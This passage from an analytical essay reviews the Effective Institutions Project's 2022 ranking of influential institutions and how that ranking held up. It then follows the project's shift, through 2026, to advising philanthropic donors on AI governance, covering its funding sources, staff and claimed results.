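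Moss confirmed to a reader that this meant studying an institution before deciding what it needed, instead of assuming from the start that it needed forecasting. He expected EIP to direct money and people to promising efforts and draw on its network of experts, rather than run programmes itself.

EIP justified this approach by arguing that the gains were highly concentrated in a few largely unrelated institutions. Its evidence was that the top ten accounted for 70 per cent of the gains, but that was a share of the total for just 41 institutions, which EIP had chosen mostly for their power. A reader pointed out that less powerful institutions might be easier to influence, and that reformers sometimes need to start with them. Animal welfare campaigners, for example, had persuaded companies to give up caged eggs before they approached lawmakers. The reader suggested running a few unlikely candidates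 through the model, such as university careers services or the small unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention.

Moss replied that the model already treated powerful institutions as harder to change, and that a donor could pay for early trials elsewhere as part of a plan to reach a bigger target. He would have been surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55 per cent across all 77 institutions on the short list. But he had moderately low confidence in the broader claim of concentration, which he called a working hypothesis. He also accepted the reader's further point that even if a few institutions offer most of the gains, a reform aimed at no particular institution could still achieve more per dollar. That concession considerably weakens the case for the system-centred approach, because a product-centred campaign might achieve more per dollar than anything EIP could find at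 the top of its list.

### How much did ease of change count?

The reader from AI governance thought the profiles were much better at explaining why each institution mattered than how anyone could change it. The reader's clearest example was Meta. EIP reported that the company's leaders had mostly not changed course under pressure from regulators, the public and their own employees, yet Meta was in both top-ten lists.

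Moss answered that the volunteers had considered who really made decisions in each institution and how its priorities changed. Where they lacked specific evidence, they assumed that an institution would be harder to influence if it was large, bureaucratic or socially distant from effective altruism. He conceded that judging these things well takes inside knowledge that EIP mostly lacked, so the estimates were "pretty fuzzy". He also thought the critic might be too pessimistic, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the president's chief of staff. Shared connections may get someone a meeting, but they are very weak evidence that a donor could change how a president makes decisions.

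Eight of the 13 top institutions were also among those the experts had named most often, although EIP had asked the experts only about power. EIP concluded that it made sense to start with the most powerful institutions. But the same overlap would appear if the tractability estimates were too vague to move institutions far up or down the list, and the model would then have largely repeated the survey. The profiles do not show which explanation is right, since they count the presence of effective altruists at DeepMind as a way in and their absence from Amazon as a sign of untapped opportunity.

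Other readers asked how to use the list. One asked how EIP proposed to influence Amazon or the president, and to what end. Moss said EIP would take up that work later in the year. EIP had described the list as a guide to where further research would be useful, and warned against treating it as a recommendation to start reforming those institutions. It did offer some speculative ideas, including a group in Congress devoted to future generations, AI safety education for Alphabet's board, and a National Security Council unit for existential risks from new technologies.

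### The ranking after 2022

EIP observed that six of its top institutions were less than 30 years old and might fade long before the end of the century its estimates covered. Several of its judgements became outdated much sooner.

Anthropic appears in the analysis only in passing, as the company founded by the researchers who had left OpenAI. By late 2026 it was one of the world's leading AI developers. EIP had drawn its candidates from existing lists and from experts' views of who already held power, a method poorly suited to finding a company founded in 2021. No expert had named FTX either, a cryptocurrency exchange that was then a major source of money for effective altruism. Moss agreed with a reader that leaving it out was an oversight and planned to include it next time, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

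OpenAI proved harder to correct than EIP had hoped. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which still included Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days, while Toner lost her seat. The altruistic roots that EIP had counted on did not give the board enough power to enforce its decision. In 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that part after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Outsiders could still influence OpenAI, but these ones had legal authority over it.

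EIP was right that the National Security Council was flexible, but that flexibility allowed a president to shrink it. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to cut the staff from 350 to about half and move many of the council's powers to the State and Defense departments. Bowman and Ordoñez (2025) reported for NPR that Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, wanted as few as 60 policy staff. The White House also objected to the layers of committees that passed options up to the president. One official told Axios that the new practice was a "complete reverse workflow", in which the president announced what he wanted and departments carried it out. Better analysis by the council's staff would then do less good, because the president may already have decided.

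Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, ran the council as acting adviser from May 2025, and *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported his formal appointment in September 2026. That summer the council was losing its Europe chief, according to *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief* (Geo News, 2026), and a deputy national security adviser, according to *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026). Such turnover quickly erodes the inside knowledge and personal connections that Moss considered essential.

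AI policy went elsewhere too. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had coordinated it for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the portfolio had passed to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, after she left. The presidency's place in the ranking has held up better than the council's, because the president decided who would handle AI in each case. The critic from AI governance had anticipated the problem in 2022, noting that if one administration can easily improve a structure, the next can undo it just as easily.

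The European Union's place in the ranking also looks justified. Its AI law, which EIP had described as in development, took effect in stages from 2024 and included rules for general-purpose models.

EIP called its first edition a pilot and promised a second for the winter of 2022–23, with better methods and more institutions. Moss later told a reader that the team was about to start on the second edition, but EIP does not appear to have published it. EIP did continue to monitor the institutions, which its *Introducing The Observatory*, the first post of its newsletter, describes as the core of its work. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* adds that EIP commissioned reports on how to improve particular institutions, and gives the National Security Council as an example.

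## 2022–2026: from ranking institutions to advising AI donors

In December 2022 the Effective Institutions Project launched the EIP Innovation Fund, a pilot fund for people trying to change how important institutions behave. EIP had already found nearly 200 opportunities and written preliminary evaluations of 45. The fund was modest, and EIP expected the best opportunities to be able to use many times more money than the fund could give, so it offered to refer them to other donors inside and outside effective altruism. Advising such donors later became EIP's main business, and AI became its main subject.

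### The Innovation Fund

A project was eligible if its theory of change included at least one important institution acting differently. Almost any policy work could meet that condition, so EIP applied two further tests. "Big if true" meant that the world would gain a great deal if the project did what it promised. A "legible theory of change" meant a clear account of how the work would change an institution's behaviour. EIP gave the example of an industry whose companies fail to cooperate on a shared problem. Paying postdoctoral researchers to publish articles about it would do badly on the second test, because nothing connects the articles to what the companies do. Bringing the companies together for talks, using a method that had worked in other high-stakes negotiations, would do better.

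The second test guards against the main weakness of the first, which is that anyone can claim a project would do enormous good. It also favours projects with a short, definite path to one decision. EIP recognised that slower work on an institution's culture and incentives might bring longer-lasting benefits, and said it would consider both kinds of work.

EIP held no open call for proposals, because it doubted it could handle one properly. It found candidates through other funders, its advisers, databases of past grants and its own research on particular institutions. After an initial screening, staff wrote up each project's strategy, its risks, the main unknowns and what an extra grant would add, often after interviewing the people involved. EIP then ran the most promising projects through the specific-strategy model. It planned to use the resulting estimates mainly to check that its reasoning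 was consistent, and the Zürich example suggests they are not reliable enough for much more than that.

EIP also wanted roughly equal numbers of projects from inside effective altruism, from its fringes and from outside, and a mix of near-term and long-term benefits. It leaned towards small, new or obscure groups, since a popular group would probably find the money elsewhere. It was most interested in projects aimed at a single institution from its ranking. A few months earlier, EIP had recommended searching across all institutions without committing to one, which is consistent with this preference if EIP does the searching and its grantees specialize.

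EIP let grantees decide how much to reveal, and accepted that some would actively keep their work secret. Secrecy can help because officials may resist a reform once they learn that an outside donor is paying for it. EIP said it might publish some of its recommendations where that was safe. It does not appear to have published a list of the Innovation Fund's grants, their sizes or their results, so nobody outside EIP can test the fund as readers could test the 2022 ranking once Moss had released its spreadsheet. An undated job advertisement carried by On Think Tanks listed the fund and a growing network of donors as outlets for EIP's recommendations, but EIP's advertisements from 2025 mention only the donors.

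### The turn to AI

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a message in which EIP said that AI governance had been a core focus since 2021 and now took up most of its resources. The shift much more likely began with the 2022 ranking. EIP's worked examples in 2021 were a Swiss aid budget and an American medicines regulator, and nobody who answered its survey that year reported a background in AI safety.

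In the EA Forum comment where he called catastrophe prevention hard to beat, Moss also said that people think of global health as the best buy in the near term because a respected charity evaluator, which looks only at causes with highly developed evidence, had picked it. For donors who don't demand certainty, this is a good reason to compare AI projects with global health, though it doesn't show that any particular AI project would be a better buy.

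From 2023, EIP aimed its AI work mostly at donors. According to InfluenceWatch, Moss became philanthropic adviser to the Laidir Foundation in January 2023, and EIP published *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance* that September. EIP then designed a workshop for AI funders with Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group. Founders Pledge reported that the participants planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. EIP also arranged a six-session course for donors with Forward Global, a network of philanthropists. It commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect American AI policy through the rest of the decade, alongside its study of how the National Security Council handles catastrophic risks.

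Founders Pledge recommended EIP to its own donors because it thought EIP could influence major actors in AI, and that the number of institutions that matter was growing as algorithms improved, open models spread and computing power became cheaper. It also valued EIP's connections with many kinds of funders. It knew of no other organisation trying both to bring large mainstream donors into AI and to get the field's separate camps talking. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* named four organisations to fund, one for each of its priorities. EIP was evidently the choice for coordination among the major players, and the others were the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Institute for Law and AI, and FAR AI.

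This is an informed endorsement, but it is mostly about EIP's potential. One of the reasons given also fits poorly with EIP's own theory. In 2022 EIP justified its approach by arguing that a few institutions offered most of the gains. If cheap computing and open models are spreading power over AI to many more organisations, a short list of targets becomes less useful and a wide network of donors becomes more useful.

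EIP continued to cover governments. *Navigating the New Reality in DC*, its primer on Washington, reports that EIP surveyed its experts a second time to update the ranking. Nearly half named the president, Congress or both among their top five institutions. Animal welfare advocates, development professionals and experts across the Global South also put the US federal government first, so worry about AI cannot fully explain the result. But EIP drew the respondents from its own network both times and asked them which institutions were most important. Their answers don't show whether a donor could change those institutions.

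### Money and staff

EIP's known income comes from both effective altruist and mainstream sources. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the only sizeable grant explicitly for AI. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* lists two grants under democracy and governance, and InfluenceWatch reports an earlier one. The largest commitment came from "one of the donors we advise", according to EIP's *(Senior) Program Officer*, a job advertisement from spring 2025.

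| Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Packard Foundation, 2022 | $300,000 over 18 months | Not given |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | $400,000 over two years | Fundraising, advising donors, research and outreach on AI governance |
| Packard Foundation, 2024 | $150,000 over one year | The Revitalizing American Governance project |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | $150,000 over one year | General support |
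| A donor EIP advises, by spring 2025 | At least $1 million over several years | Expanding EIP's capacity and impact |

Sources disagree on how much EA Funds gave early on. The EA Forum lists over $45,000 by July 2022, while InfluenceWatch lists $95,000 for 2021 alone.

The last row of the table matters most for EIP's independence. An adviser that depends on a client for much of its budget will find it harder to tell that client to fund something else, or that an earlier grant failed. Still, a client who pays for advice presumably finds it useful, which is some evidence of its quality.

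By March 2025 EIP had the equivalent of roughly ten full-time staff, including consultants, according to another of its job advertisements, *Managing Director* (2025). EIP expected to oversee at least $40 million in grants over two years and planned to add climate, global development and animal welfare to its subjects by the end of 2025. A later advertisement, *AI Governance Senior Associate / Program Officer*, for a post EIP hoped to fill in early 2026, raised the forecast to $45 million and left out the three new subjects. According to this advertisement, EIP supported giving by two family offices, which manage the wealth of rich families, and by a wider network. The new recruit would help find the top 20 to 40 organisations to fund in AI.

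These are forecasts of grants that EIP would research and recommend, with donors supplying most of the money. Choosing grants is only part of the work. EIP's *(Senior) Program Officer / Correspondent* (2025), a job advertisement for journalists who had covered Washington or the technology industry, allotted 40 per cent of the job to research and investigation, 30 per cent to grantmaking and advice, and 30 per cent to writing and other communication.

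### The Foundation Layer

In *The Foundation Layer* (2026), Tyler John, EIP's senior programme officer for AI, sets out a philanthropic strategy for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which would involve much larger sums. He argues for philanthropy as a response to AI risk and says where the money should go.

The sums available have grown greatly. According to an essay from *The Counterfactual*, reposted on the EA Forum, the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. One-thousandth of the foundation's equity would be $180 million, four times what EIP expected to oversee in two years.

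New donors may not spend such money well without help. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes people who become rich suddenly, get conflicting advice from lawyers and colleagues, and go back to work without giving. Others fund the first credible organisation with a good pitch. The financial industry's standard answer is a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but can hold the money for years before it reaches a charity.

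John manages a fund that follows his strategy. The Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* lists five areas:

- **Alignment science**, to make AI follow instructions reliably.
- **Nonproliferation and verification**, meaning technology that keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading and checks whether countries are obeying international treaties.
- **Defensive technology** against pandemics that AI helps someone to cause.
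- **Avoiding concentrated power**, through audits of AI models, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools that help people coordinate, and economic rules that give people better incentives.
- **Talent and infrastructure** for the other four.

The list shows how far EIP had moved from its starting point. The new fund is what EIP's 2022 analysis called issue-centred, because it begins with the dangers of AI and looks for ways to reduce them. Much of the money would go to technology. A better defence against pandemics could save lives even if no government or company made better decisions, so some of these grants might not have met the Innovation Fund's one firm condition. The grants may still be better than anything an institutional reformer could offer, but their success would provide little evidence about whether EIP's original idea works.

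The later job advertisement credits John with five years' experience directing $70 million in grants on AI governance and catastrophic risks. That is his personal record, and not all of it can be credited to EIP or the new fund. He previously led AI governance grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, according to its profile of him. He then worked independently with a grant made through Manifund, a funding platform. The person who approved that grant agreed to keep some details of his plans private. EIP does not appear to have published how much the Foundation Layer Fund has raised or spent.

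### What EIP has changed

Beyond advising donors, EIP says it wants technology companies, governments and international bodies to prepare for the full range of what AI might do, and to give society time to agree on how to develop it. Founders Pledge lists several ways to achieve this, including introducing AI labs to safety researchers, building coalitions for particular reforms, and producing reports in which credible insiders argue for changes to their institutions.

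Most of the evidence concerns funders. By March 2025, EIP had run four workshops for dozens of funders who together give hundreds of millions of dollars in AI grants. According to the advertisement carried by On Think Tanks, it had educated nearly 200 funders about AI governance. These figures show that EIP can reach important donors, but it has not shown which of those grants they made differently after attending the workshops.

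EIP also claims two results outside philanthropy. One is that it coordinated "critical and timely funding" for two organisations that were instrumental in passing the first major AI law in the Western world. This is presumably the European Union's AI Act, but EIP's job advertisements name neither the law nor the organisations. Even if both groups were instrumental, EIP's own contribution could be small. Suppose they raised the law's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, that the money EIP coordinated paid for a fifth of their work, and that they would have raised half of that money anyway. If results scale with money, EIP's part is:

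10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point

One point would still be an excellent return on a modest grant when the law covers a whole continent. But EIP has published none of the three inputs that its own method requires.

EIP also claims that it helped improve safety practices at a major AI research lab through "increased investment and internal integration". The advertisement on On Think Tanks makes a similar claim about responsible AI development at a major technology company, which may refer to the same episode. EIP doesn't identify the company or any practice that changed in either version. A lab might well refuse to let an outside group take credit in public, so the omission isn't evidence against the claim, but donors have to take EIP's word for it. For the National Security Council, the record shows a research project but no resulting change, and staffing decisions under President Trump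 have since altered the council.

### Is it better to work through donors?

EIP's staff of ten is too small to work closely with every institution on its list. By guiding $40 million, EIP can support specialists who already know a ministry or a company, and can redirect the money when an administration changes or a new lab becomes important. Donors may also have access that EIP lacks. If its future clients include people who got rich from AI companies, EIP will be advising owners of institutions it hopes to improve. That could give EIP access to those companies, but it could also discourage EIP from recommending grants that threaten them.

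EIP's most distinctive asset is perhaps its ability to connect rival camps. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a division between people concerned with present harms such as discrimination and people concerned with catastrophe, although both want some of the same things, such as independent audits. Mainstream foundations have substantial money on their side of this division. The MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme by ten foundations, including Packard, to give people a stake in AI's future. EIP has taken money from both Packard and Open Philanthropy, so it is better placed than most effective altruist groups to talk to both camps. It is less clear how well EIP can work across party lines. InfluenceWatch, run by a conservative research group, describes EIP's philanthropic partners as left of centre,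 and that reputation could hinder work with a Republican White House.

The price of this reach is distance. EIP advises a donor, who funds a group, which tries to persuade an institution, whose decision may or may not improve anyone's life. The value of the advice is the difference between what the donor did and what the donor would have done otherwise:

value of advice = good done by the recommended grant − good done by the donor's alternative

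If a recommended grant does 10 units of good, the advice is worth about 10 if the donor would have left the money idle, but only 2 if the donor would have found a grant that does 8 without help. The donors in Fortune's account, who give late or almost at random, are therefore the ones an adviser can help most. An experienced AI funder at one of EIP's workshops probably has less to gain, although a small improvement to a very large budget can still do a lot of good.

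Advisers in this field also get little useful feedback on what works because, as Campos and Schiff point out, some of the dangers lie in the future. In 2025 a critic argued that AI safety grantmakers make this worse by judging applications informally. Several leading funders had turned down his AI policy group, so he had a stake in the argument. He said the grantmakers had almost no experience of mainstream philanthropy, where funders often publish scoring rules, weight each criterion and explain their decisions. One grantmaker had told him that applicants might chase the scores, for instance by filling a calendar with pointless meetings in Congress. The critic replied, reasonably, that a funder can score the quality of meetings too, and can overrule the total if it explains why.

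EIP was not among the funders he examined, and in some respects it does better than his description. Moss had spent years working with mainstream foundations, and the Innovation Fund published its tests and required written evaluations. But EIP did not weight the tests or invite open applications, and it does not appear to have published its decisions. Confidentiality explains only part of this, because EIP could write down a forecast before each grant and later report how many came true without naming any grantees. It had a similar idea in 2022, when it said it would start with slightly safer grants to find out how accurate its judgements of risk were, but it does not appear to have published the results.
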